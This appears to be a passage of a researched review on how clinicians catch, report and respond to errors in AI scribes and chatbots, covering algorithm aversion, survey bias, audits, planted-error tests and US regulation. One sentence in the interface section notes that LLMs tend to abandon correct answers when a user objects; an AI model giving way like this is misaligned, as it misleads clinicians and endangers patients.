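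Survey answers often don't show which of these happened. In a survey of clinicians by Kim and colleagues, some said they "ceased use" after a hallucination. They probably didn't mean discarding a single answer, but they could have meant any of the other three.

### The original experiments on algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes comes from five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or on a statistical model's.

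Before participants made this choice, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students next to the true results. Another made its own predictions and saw how accurate they were, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. The model was more accurate than the participants on average, but anyone who saw its performance also saw its mistakes.

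In all four experiments that varied what people saw, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's predictions saw the model outperform the human, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. In a second task, predicting how US states rank by airline passengers, the human predictions had nearly twice the model's error, and people still avoided the model.

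Seeing the model make mistakes consistently lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing the human make mistakes did not always have the same effect. People who had seen neither were more confident in the model. The aversion was therefore mainly a reaction to errors rather than a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) also point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that research does not always support the idea that people distrust algorithms.

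High expectations may explain part of the reaction. In the largest experiment, people with no experience of the airline model expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked 6 perfectly. A doctor who expects an AI scribe to be almost perfect could be disappointed in the same way.

The experiments probably exaggerate how readily doctors would stop using a tool. The participants were lab volunteers, mostly in their early twenties, and online workers. They had to accept all of the model's predictions or none, whereas a doctor can correct a draft and keep the rest. They also saw the true result after each practice prediction, so they couldn't miss the model's errors, while doctors miss many of the errors their tools make.

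### What happens to clinicians' trust after an error?

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of research with clinicians, cites studies in which trust fell significantly after people saw an AI system make errors, even though the system was performing as well as expected. But 10 of the review's 57 studies described problems such as over-reliance and automation bias.

Repeated errors don't always reduce trust. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, rated their trust in AI recommendations across 21 written cases. Trust declined over one series of cases and stayed fairly stable over the other. Participants also trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones before they got any feedback, so they were partly judging each recommendation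 on its merits.

An AI system's errors may reduce trust more when the user already knows the right answer. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* describes an experiment in which an AI system checked whether a prescription contained the right drug. When the system wrongly rejected a correct drug, trust fell more if the pharmacist had already accepted the drug than if the pharmacist could see the system's verdict from the start.

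This is the closest evidence on whether mistakes in easy cases are especially damaging, although the experiment did not compare easy cases with hard ones. If the same is true of LLMs, doctors' trust will depend mainly on the errors they can recognise. A doctor may stop trusting a scribe within a day if it confuses a patient's left and right knee, but keep trusting a chatbot that gives an outdated dose of an unfamiliar drug, even though the dosing error could be more dangerous.

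There is little evidence on whether clinicians' trust recovers. People may be slow to forgive an AI system because they don't expect it to improve. In a study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review, cites two studies in which patients held a similar view of AI systems, and this view made trust harder to repair.

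This view is partly right for LLMs, because correcting one draft doesn't usually change how the model writes the next. But vendors replace their models often, so a doctor who gave up an AI scribe two years ago may be avoiding errors that the current version no longer makes. The doctor would need to try it again to find out.

Distrust is harmful when the tool is right. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports an experiment on Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, in which examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. The paper suggests algorithm aversion as a possible explanation, especially among experienced examiners. However, experts who are confident in their own judgement would do the same even if they had never seen the tool fail.

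### How radiologists handled conflicting results before LLMs

A 2019 field study shows that doctors can value a tool even when its results usually differ from their own. For the study, reported in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a US hospital for ten months. The radiologists read each image themselves before opening the AI tool's result. In most cases the result differed from their own reading, and it never came with an explanation.

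When radiologists looking for lung cancer disagreed with the tool, they returned to the scan, changed the contrast, compared it with older scans, and then accepted or overruled the tool's result. Sometimes they added a nodule they had missed. One radiologist held back a report when the tool was down, explaining that "every now and then it picks up something real".

Breast radiologists usually glanced at the areas the tool marked and dismissed them. They had less than three minutes per patient on average, and they felt the tool mostly marked tissue they had already judged to be harmless. They had in effect stopped using the tool, but they still opened its results, so they would have appeared as active users in a usage log.

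The lung radiologists put up with frequent disagreement with their tool because it occasionally found something important. For the breast radiologists, such disagreement added work with little apparent benefit. Lebovitz and colleagues couldn't tell whether ignoring the breast tool was a mistake, because they lacked patients' long-term outcomes.

Users of AI scribes make a similar trade. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, physicians were largely negative about the accuracy and style of the notes but clearly positive about the effect on their workload. For some users, the trade isn't worth it. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* reports that editing and proofreading sometimes offset the time saved. The scribe's net promoter score, the share of enthusiastic users minus the share of unhappy ones, was 0.

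### How many clinicians have stopped using AI scribes, and why?

The most detailed figures come from the UK. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 general practitioners in September and October 2025. Of these, 240 (40%) were using an AI scribe and 136 (23%) had used one in the past. The past users gave these reasons for stopping, and could choose more than one:

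| Reason for stopping | Past users | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of practice support | 44 | 32.4% |
| Medicolegal and liability issues | 38 | 27.9% |
| Scribe no longer available | 24 | 17.6% |
| Concerns around the use of AI scribes | 20 | 14.7% |
| High costs | 20 | 14.7% |
| Lack of perceived benefits | 13 | 9.6% |
| Official communication asking them to stop | 12 | 8.8% |
| Negative media reports | 5 | 3.7% |
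| Other | 17 | 12.5% |

The list had no option for inaccurate notes, so the survey can't show how often errors made people stop. Some respondents may have chosen "concerns" or "lack of perceived benefits" because of errors, but at most 33 people (24%) chose either reason. Worries about liability could also stem from errors. But respondents could write in their own reasons, and the published examples, which range from the end of a trial to a broken microphone, don't include inaccuracy.

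Most of these doctors (65%) intended to use an AI scribe again, and only 6% did not intend to. Many had stopped because of their circumstances, such as a practice that didn't support the tool. The sample came from a market research company and overrepresented young and male doctors, so the percentages may differ for UK general practitioners as a whole.

Two other evaluations include errors among the reasons for stopping, but neither gives a count. In a regional pilot in England, some primary care staff stopped using a scribe built into the record system before the pilot ended. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* attributes this largely to limited functions, inaccurate text and templates that were hard to change.

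Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the US gave an ambient scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025 (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025, *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*). By the end of March, 1,223 had used it, but 191 of them (16%) had not used it in the previous 30 days. Some of the 191 may have been on leave or seen few patients. The reasons clinicians gave for limiting or stopping their use included errors, wordy notes, and editing that took longer than their old way of working. Some felt that the scribe couldn't handle patients with many complex problems, which is a reason to stop using it for those visits but keep it for others.

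No study found so far gives similar figures for chatbots. A hospital can count log-ins to an AI scribe it pays for, but it may not know whether a doctor has used ChatGPT or stopped using it.

### Why surveys of current users miss those who left

A survey of only current users will include few people who stopped using a tool, whatever their reasons. In Derksen and colleagues' survey, 136 of the 376 doctors who had ever used a scribe (36%) had stopped. Surveying only current users would have missed all 136 and made scribes look safer, because past users were more likely to see risks in them.

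Suppose 100 doctors start using a chatbot, 40 of them encounter a serious error, and 10 of those 40 stop using it. A survey of the 90 remaining users would show that 30 (33%) had encountered a serious error and that none of them had stopped, even though 40% of the original 100 encountered one and a quarter of those stopped.

The way a survey defines a user can also obscure who has stopped using AI. In the Romanian survey, Stoiacovici and colleagues classed everyone who used AI less than once a week as a non-user. They divided non-users into occasional users, who had used AI for documentation in the previous three months, and "never-users". A doctor who had used ChatGPT every day but stopped four months before the survey would apparently have counted as a never-user.

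Even if a survey goes to everyone who ever used a tool, those who stopped using it may not answer. At Vanderbilt, 91% of respondents said they would be disappointed to lose the scribe, but only 209 of the 947 clinicians surveyed replied. The roughly 190 who gave that answer make up 20% of everyone surveyed, so the true share could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the nonrespondents would be disappointed, to 98%, if all of them would. It is probably well inside that range, but Wright and colleagues acknowledge that enthusiastic users may have been more likely to reply.

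### When is stopping the right choice?

A doctor should stop using a tool for a task if its benefit, minus the cost of checking and the harm from errors that get through, is lower than that of the alternative. The alternative might be typing the note, opening a drug reference or using another AI tool. It has errors of its own, which also count. In symbols, stopping is right when:

B − C < (e₁ − e₂)H

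B is the time the tool saves compared with the alternative, before any checking, and C is the time spent checking. The share of outputs with an uncaught error is e₁ for the tool and e₂ for the alternative, where e₁ is p(1 − vd) from the earlier formula. H is the harm of one uncaught error, measured as the time a doctor would be willing to spend to prevent it. The doctor needs to make this comparison separately for each task.

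#### A case where stopping is right

Suppose a doctor takes 30 seconds to look up a drug dose with a general chatbot and one minute to find it in a drug reference. If the doctor checks every chatbot answer in the reference, each dose takes 90 seconds instead of 60, and the doctor relies on the reference either way. The chatbot only adds time, so the doctor should stop using it for this task.

Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong dose in 2% of lookups and the doctor misreads the reference in 0.1%. Over 1,000 lookups, relying on the chatbot without checking would save the doctor 500 minutes but produce 20 wrong doses instead of one. Few doctors would accept an additional wrong dose for about every 26 minutes saved.

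The doctor could reach this conclusion without seeing the chatbot make a mistake. The same reasoning applies whenever a proper check means redoing the whole task the old way. It wouldn't apply if the doctor asked the chatbot for possible drug interactions they hadn't thought of, because the chatbot might suggest one they would never have looked up.

#### A case where stopping is wrong

Suppose a doctor wants to stop using their AI scribe after finding "Continue tacrolimus" in a draft. Rotenstein and colleagues studied 8,581 US clinicians, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adoption in this study was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments. This figure should already include most of the time spent editing drafts. If the doctor writes 20 notes in an eight-hour day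 of appointments, the scribe would save about 13 hours over 1,000 notes.

Suppose 6% of the scribe's drafts contain a serious error, compared with 3% of the notes that the doctor types and signs.

| How the doctor writes 1,000 notes | Serious errors in drafts | Errors caught | Errors left in signed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe, catching two-thirds of errors | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Scribe, catching half | 60 | 30 | 30 |
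| Scribe, catching one-third | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Typing | – | – | 30 |

If the doctor catches two-thirds of the errors, giving up the scribe would be algorithm aversion, because the doctor would lose the 13 hours it saves and the notes would contain 10 additional serious errors. If they catch half, the notes are equally safe with or without the scribe, and it still saves time. If they catch only a third, the scribe saves 13 hours but leaves 10 additional errors, or one for every 80 minutes saved, and stopping is probably right.

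The decision therefore depends more on how many errors the doctor catches than on the tacrolimus error itself. At a 6% error rate, a doctor who writes 20 notes a day should expect about one draft a day to contain a serious error, so finding one is not surprising. In the planted-error experiments, the best catch rate was about half. A doctor who remembers the consultation and checks every drug line may do better, but shouldn't assume so.

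Doctors also rarely know the error rate of their own notes, because nobody systematically checks them. They see the scribe's mistakes whenever they correct a draft, but their own may go unnoticed for years. This makes the scribe look worse, even if it is safer.

One error can justify stopping if it reveals a fault that will recur and that the doctor can't easily catch. For example, if a doctor discovers that an AI scribe drops parts of what an interpreter says, they should stop using it for consultations with an interpreter, but they have little reason to stop using it for other consultations.

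### What if a doctor switches to an unapproved tool?

Whether stopping makes patients safer depends on what the doctor does next. A doctor who stops using the hospital's scribe may go back to typing notes or open a chatbot in a browser. In the Romanian survey, 89% of regular users used ChatGPT for documentation, and anyone can start using it without the hospital's involvement.

Official warnings don't necessarily end the use of unapproved tools. In June 2025, NHS England asked general practitioners to stop using AI scribes that did not meet its standards, and said that liability lay with the individual user or practice. Three months later, 40% of the doctors in Derksen and colleagues' survey were using a scribe. Current and past users named 34 products, although only a handful of vendors had proactively met the standards. The vendors of the two most popular products, Heidi and Accurx, say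 they comply, so many of these doctors may have been using an acceptable tool. But 63% of current users had chosen a scribe on a colleague's recommendation, while 26% had one that their practice had commissioned.

Approval can make a tool more frustrating to use. In the English pilot, the supplier had to validate and test changes to the built-in scribe's prompts and templates, which caused delays. Clinicians who had already used a stand-alone scribe generally preferred the stand-alone one. It may have been approved too, but a doctor who waits weeks for a better template has a reason to look for a tool they can change themselves.

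None of these studies tracked how many doctors moved from an approved tool to an unapproved one. A hospital that sees use of its scribe fall can't tell from the log-ins whether doctors are typing their own notes again or pasting them into ChatGPT. If a doctor types a few remembered points into an unapproved chatbot after the appointment, there will be no recording or transcript to check the note against, and the hospital may never learn that an AI system wrote it. This is a problem even though the chatbot might write more accurate notes than the approved scribe.

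## What would make checking reliable in a hospital or clinic?

A doctor who corrects an AI draft, discards it or stops using the tool protects only their own patients, because colleagues who use the same tool may get the same error. Errors that a doctor misses can spread even further. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that people copy, summarise and code signed notes, and that other AI tools use them as input.

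### Where can a doctor report an AI error?

The quickest way to report a false answer is a feedback button in the tool itself. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied an LLM system built into the health record at a US academic medical centre, where users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each answer. Between September 2025 and April 2026, they did so in 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Resident doctors used the system often but rarely gave feedback, while nurses gave it much more readily. A thumbs-down doesn't necessarily mean the answer was false, because users also reject correct answers whose style or focus doesn't suit them.

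Ratings also leave out the errors that users don't notice. *Do No Harm?* (2026) compared hallucination scores for 1,000 medical chatbots on the web with their user reviews and found almost no correlation (between −0.04 and 0.07). The reviewers weren't necessarily clinicians, who might notice more errors.

Written comments can be more useful. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how a team sorted 107 feedback entries into themes and changed the software and prompts in response. The most common complaint, in 42 entries, was that the agent failed to turn an instruction into an action in the patient's chart. Error reports fell from 78.6% of feedback in September to 30.0% in December. This suggests that the fixes worked, but these percentages are shares of comments, not error rates, and they would also fall if clinicians tired of reporting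 errors.

Hospitals also have incident systems, where staff report medical errors and near misses. The system at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health service for veterans, receives about 180,000 reports a year. Inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). At the time, VA staff were using two general-purpose chat tools for clinical work.

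These tools very likely made some serious errors. The Inspector General cites a study of LLM-written clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%. If uncorrected, 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or management. If 1.5% of sentences are hallucinated, 100 notes of 30 sentences each would contain about 20 hallucinations this serious.

Reports may be missing partly because staff classify incidents by their outcome. If a patient receives the wrong drug because of an AI summary, staff may report a medication error without mentioning AI. The VA also had no way to identify records that AI had helped to write, so it couldn't look for similar cases later. After inspectors raised these problems, the VA planned to add an AI category to the incident system and teach staff to recognise and report AI-related events by April 2027.

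Staff under-report other incidents too. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that more than 95% of safety events documented in medical records never reach official reports.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports about AI devices in the US Food and Drug Administration's database for 2010–2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them. The two products with the most reports were a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, so the data are of little use for understanding LLMs. No report gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional.

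Near misses, like a doctor correcting a dangerous draft before signing it, seldom appear in such databases. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which only 4% described near misses.

A hospital can make AI errors easier to report by putting a button next to each draft. The button would attach the draft, the doctor's correction, the date and the model version to the report, so the doctor would only need to choose a type of error. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events, which could reduce doctors' fear of blame. The hospital should also tag every document that an AI tool helped to write, so that staff can use one report to find other documents with the same fault.

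Clinicians also need to know that the reporting route exists. In the Romanian survey, only about one in five respondents knew of any institutional guidance on generative AI (11 of the 56 regular users and 15 of the 70 others).

### Showing where each statement came from

Better reporting helps after someone has noticed an error. Changes to the interface could help clinicians notice more of them. Sun and Sun make five proposals:

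- Link every key claim to the passage it came from, with the document type, the author's role and the date.
- Mark what the record documents separately from what the model inferred.
- Regularly rebuild the picture of the case from the latest data, instead of relying on earlier conversations.
- Let clinicians flag "I disagree", which prompts the system to show evidence against its answer and log how the disagreement ended.
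- Give more weight to better evidence, so that a specialist's note doesn't count the same as a radiology report, and point out conflicts.

The proposals come from three cases in which one general practitioner used one AI assistant, and Sun and Sun did not test them. Some could also backfire. LLMs tend to change their answers when a user objects, so an "I disagree" button might lead the model to abandon a correct answer. It would be safer if the button retrieved conflicting passages from the record without asking the model to reconsider.

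Source links mainly help clinicians by replacing a search through the record with a click. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports for 24 cases in an interface that paired the text with chart data. They said the pairing helped them find information, but the reviews took as long as before because the physicians were still responsible for the reports and had to check everything.

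Links can also make a false statement more convincing. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who thought a cited passage supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one. An unopened link could have a similar effect by suggesting that the claim has a sound basis. In *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI*, Lee, Davis and colleagues (2026) advise emergency physicians to prefer tools that cite sources and then to evaluate those sources. This is expert advice, not a trial result, and a busy doctor may choose such a tool without evaluating its sources. A hospital can log how often doctors open the links. To find out whether links reduce errors, it could switch them on for randomly chosen wards and compare errors in signed documents from those wards and the others.

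Links from a summary to the record don't help clinicians notice omissions. If the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, it has no link to that allergy in the record.

If the summary in the simulated records had labelled "due to worsening control" in the metformin sentence as inferred, the doctor would have known to check the reason for the higher dose. But a model that invents a fact may also label it as documented. The software could reduce this risk by allowing the "documented" label only for statements that link to a passage, though someone would still have to check that the passage supports the statement.

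### Flagging doubtful statements and likely omissions

Bedi and colleagues built a tool, CARE, that marks the parts of a summary that most need checking. It puts red flags on summary sentences that the source may not support, and blue flags on source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. An LLM scores every sentence, and the hospital uses a sample of documents with known errors to set the score thresholds for flags.

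The hospital also chooses how much risk to accept. For example, it can set the threshold so that at most 15% of summaries are expected to contain an unflagged hallucination. The 15% limit is an average for documents like those in the sample, so the risk could be higher for a particular patient or type of patient.

The red flags worked fairly well on discharge summaries. An average summary had about 36 sentences, about three of them hallucinated. The tool flagged eight sentences and caught 95% of the hallucinations, so a doctor could concentrate on those eight. About 13% of the summaries still contained at least one unflagged hallucination. An LLM labelled the hallucinations for this test. On a separate set of 46 documents labelled by clinicians, the tool caught 88%.

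The blue flags were much less practical because a doctor checking them would still have to read most of the source text. The tool flagged an average of 236 sentences per patient, or about two-thirds of that text, to catch about 91% of the omissions from discharge summaries.

Bedi and colleagues also tested the tool in their preliminary study with clinicians. The share of omissions covered rose from 50.4% without the tool to 79.0% with it, and the reviews took no longer. But the 79.0% appears to count omissions that the tool displayed, whether or not the clinician recognised them. The share that clinicians detected themselves rose only to 60.3%, which was not a statistically significant increase. The three clinicians in the study co-wrote the paper.

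Flagging possible errors can make doctors less careful with the rest of the text. A doctor who reads only the flagged sentences can't catch more errors than the tool flags, so a doctor who used to catch half of the errors would do worse with a tool that flags 40% of them.

Unell and colleagues tested a different kind of warning, in which a model estimates, before the LLM writes an answer, the risk that the user will reject it. When they compared a rejected answer with an accepted one, the model had given the rejected one the higher risk about 72% of the time. Its predictions improved when they included the user's profession and department and which LLM would answer. But the model was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it can't be expected to warn about false answers that users like.

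### Auditing a sample of outputs

In an audit, a reviewer compares a random sample of AI outputs with the full record. This can reveal errors that went unreported because nobody noticed them. The reviewer should see both the AI draft and the signed version to measure how many errors the doctors caught. For example, if 20 of 100 drafts contain a serious error and 12 still contain it after signing, the doctors corrected 8 of the 20, or 40%.

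*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a safety evaluation that relied on clinicians auditing a random sample of their own notes. This takes few resources, but a clinician who missed an error the first time may well miss it again. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests a better form of self-audit. For about 1 in 20 notes, the clinician writes or dictates a brief version before looking at the AI draft, then compares the two. The draft can't influence the clinician's version, so the comparison can also reveal omissions. A doctor with 20 consultations a day would do this about once a day.

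To compare error rates over time, a hospital has to review AI notes to the same standard each time. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's evaluation of 385 consultations in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. If a hospital switched from the clinicians' review to the automated one, its measured error rate would roughly quadruple even though the AI scribe had not changed. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, mention an instrument that Biro and colleagues developed and validated for assessing scribe output, so a hospital may not need to design its own.

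LLMs could review every document instead of a sample, but they are poor at finding omissions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that hospitals keep logs of these LLM reviewers, track their versions and revalidate them regularly. It also suggests a "silent mode", in which the LLM reviews real cases but clinicians don't see its verdicts until researchers have assessed its reliability.

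Small audits give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If a reviewer finds serious errors in 10 of 100 summaries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 17%. If the reviewer finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At 15 minutes per summary, reviewing 100 takes 25 hours.

The hospital also needs to repeat the audit when the vendor changes the model, but it may not know when that happens. None of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested provided a version number. The hospital could ask for advance notice of updates in its contract.

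### Planting test errors

A hospital could also plant errors to keep doctors alert. The software would occasionally change a dose or delete an allergy in a draft, record whether the doctor corrects the error, and reveal the test when the doctor tries to sign. Doctors would learn about errors they had missed, which rarely happens in ordinary work. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

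The planted-error experiments did not measure whether regular tests make clinicians catch more errors, so a hospital should compare wards with and without the tests before assuming that they do.

Even if the tests don't improve vigilance, they can help the hospital estimate how many real errors doctors miss. Suppose doctors correct 60 of 100 planted errors, along with 30 real errors in the same drafts. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, those 30 are about 60% of the total, so the drafts contained about 50 real errors and doctors missed about 20. If real errors are harder to spot, doctors missed more. The planted errors should therefore resemble real errors that audits have found.

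The tests can't reliably rank individual doctors, because a doctor who catches five of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 24% to 76%. If one draft in 100 contains a test, a doctor who signs 20 drafts a day will need ten weeks to collect ten results. A department of 20 such doctors would collect 100 results in five weeks, and if they caught half, the range for the department's catch rate would be about 40–60%.

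The greatest danger of planting errors as a test is that one reaches a patient. The software must restore the correct text before anyone else can read the document, even if the doctor closes the draft or the computer crashes. Drafts about fictional patients would avoid this risk, but doctors might recognise them and read them more carefully than usual. Planted errors may also make doctors think the tool is worse than it is, and some could stop using it.

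### Time and training

Checking takes time that doctors may not have. A doctor who discharges four patients a day and spends six minutes checking each summary would use 24 of the 26 minutes a day that the Romanian users said AI saved them. If the hospital has already filled the saved time with extra patients, the doctor will have to check less or work longer. A hospital should time the checks in a pilot and reserve those minutes in the schedule before it counts any time as saved.

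In the American Medical Association survey, 92% of physicians said they wanted more education and training on AI. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of UK general practitioners in which 95% of those who used generative chatbots at work reported no professional training.

General courses may not be enough, since flawed recommendations still misled the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend showing clinicians realistic omissions and fabrications in the language they work in. For example, doctors in a training session could check five AI-drafted summaries against the records and then see which errors they had missed. Three months later, the hospital could test whether the training worked by giving new summaries to both these doctors and a group who had not yet had the session.

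### Which tasks need a full check?

Doctors can't check everything thoroughly, so a hospital needs rules about where a full check is necessary. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a pilot in which users tried LLMs on ten tasks. The users reported no critical errors in six of the tasks, including writing emails, translating and simplifying reports.

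The pilot counted only the errors that users reported, so it doesn't show that all six tasks are safe without a full check. A doctor can easily check an email in their own language, but not a translation into a language they don't speak. Users said that checking the AI system's suggested diagnosis codes saved little time over looking the codes up by hand, so the hospital has little reason to use AI for this task.

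Safeguards should depend on the task rather than the product. The VA tested its AI scribe before deployment and monitored it afterwards, among other safeguards, but did not apply these safeguards to its general-purpose chat tools. Yet of the 135 prompts staff had shared for the chat tools, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas the chat tools write new text that can end up in a patient's record.

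A workable rule might require a full check of any AI output that enters the record, goes to a patient or could change treatment. Doctors could skim other outputs and skip the check for rough personal notes.

### A checking plan for AI-drafted discharge summaries

A discharge summary describes a patient's hospital stay for the clinicians who take over. It needs a full check because those clinicians usually did not see the patient in hospital and may act on anything in it. The plan below is an example, and a hospital would need to test it and replace the assumed times with its own.

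Before opening the AI draft, the discharging doctor lists the main diagnosis, the important treatment changes and anything that still needs to happen. The draft can't influence this list, so the doctor can use it to check whether the draft omits any of these points. The other checks use sources that the AI system did not write.

| What to check | Who checks it | Source | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|---|
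| Missing key points | Discharging doctor | The doctor's own list | 2 min |
| Diagnoses, procedures and test results | Discharging doctor | Original laboratory, radiology and operation reports | 4 min |
| Pending results and follow-up appointments | Discharging doctor | Laboratory and booking systems | 2 min |
| Allergies and all medicines started, stopped or changed | Pharmacist | Allergy record, drug chart and dispensing history | 5 min |
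| Medicines and instructions for home | Nurse | The patient or a carer | 3 min |

The checks take 16 minutes per patient, half of it the doctor's time. For 100 discharges a week, that comes to almost 27 hours. Staff should check medicines and explain them to the patient whoever writes the summary, so AI does not add all of this time. Each week, a clinician who did not treat the patients also audits five randomly chosen summaries against the full record. At 20 minutes each, this adds 1 hour and 40 minutes.

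Anyone who finds an error before the doctor signs the summary corrects it and presses the report button, which sends the details to the hospital's patient safety team and the vendor. The report form can borrow categories such as factual errors, omissions, hallucinations, unclear language and contradictions from *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the protocol for a study of AI-written discharge documents.

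If someone finds an error after the doctor has signed the summary, the doctor corrects it and contacts the patient and the clinicians who received it. The doctor also files a report in the hospital's incident system and marks it as AI-related. If the error harmed a patient and the tool is a regulated medical device, the safety team reports it to the regulator.

Suppose doctors stop a patient's blood thinner because of bleeding, but the AI's draft summary lists it among the medicines to continue. The pharmacist sees on the drug chart that it was stopped, corrects the draft and reports the error. The safety team then uses the AI tags to find the last 60 signed summaries for patients whose medicines changed in hospital. Four contain the same kind of error, so staff phone those patients that day and send corrected summaries to their doctors.

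The team discovers that the tool has been copying the medication list from the admission note. Until the vendor fixes this, the hospital switches off that part of the draft and fills in the medicines directly from the drug chart. After the fix, the team audits another 60 summaries and finds no such errors. The true rate could still be as high as about 5%, not far below the 7% found before the fix, so the pharmacist keeps checking every list.

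## Can regulators and employers rely on the doctor to catch the error?

Regulators and health services in the US and Europe expect a person to oversee clinical AI, and many treat the doctor's review as a main safeguard against false outputs. The case for relying on that review has four premises:

1. The doctor is responsible for the care that follows from the output.
2. The doctor can see what the output is based on.
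3. The doctor has the skill and the time to judge it.
4. A doctor who doubts an output will act on the doubt.

If all four are true, few errors should reach patients.

Responsibility gives doctors a reason to check, but it doesn't make errors easier to see. Junior clinicians caught no more hallucinations when the clinical stakes were higher.

The basis of an AI output is often hard to find. The doctor in Shenzhen, for example, had to search a patient's record for the origin of an MRI finding. References only partly solve this because, as Ashoo points out, a model can summarise each source accurately and still combine them into a wrong conclusion. He adds that an LLM's explanation of its answer is also generated text and may not accurately describe how the model reached that answer.

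Doctors also have limited skill and time for catching errors. Clinicians missed about half or more of the planted errors, and checking can use up most of the time that AI saves. Doctors do not always act on their doubts either. The dermatology physicians gave up a correct answer in about a third of the decisions where the system contradicted it.

A doctor's review therefore removes some errors, but nobody should assume that it removes nearly all of them.

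### What do US medical boards and states require?

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline US doctors. In April 2024, it adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* as guidance for those boards. Under this policy, the physician is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and should be accountable for any harm.

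A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a reason. Without one, the decision may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from a recommendation should document why. If the algorithm is too complex to explain step by step, the doctor should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output.

The policy also expects doctors to know about a tool's design and training data. Few doctors could find this out for themselves, given that none of the three commercial scribes in the census of notes provided even a version number.

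Doctors must also review records that AI helps to create. According to the FSMB, state boards based 6% of their disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019 on inadequate records. A board could therefore discipline a doctor for signing an inaccurate AI note without a new rule about AI.

A doctor can't necessarily pass the responsibility to an employer who chose the tool. The Oregon Medical Board's *Artificial Augmented Intelligence* (2024) holds doctors responsible for the care they provide and says they should be able to assess the quality of AI outputs, regardless of who brought the AI into the practice.

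Some states require review by law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review all records created with AI according to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients they use AI. Civil penalties can reach $5,000 for each negligent violation and $25,000 for each knowing or intentional one.

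The bill introduced in the Texas Legislature would have required practitioners to review AI information "to ensure the accuracy" of that information. The final text refers to the board's standards instead, so a doctor who reviews a note properly but misses an error may still have complied. Because the requirement is a condition for using AI in diagnosis, it is unclear whether a doctor who uses AI only to draft notes is covered.

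All these rules assume that a doctor is there to review the output. In May, FSMB (2026) announced a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards. The workgroup will focus particularly on AI tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision.

### When does a doctor's review replace a regulator's?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that software supporting clinical decisions must meet to fall outside the legal definition of a device. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also be intended to let the professional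 independently review the basis for its recommendations, rather than rely primarily on them.

To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. Developers can choose another way to make independent review possible.

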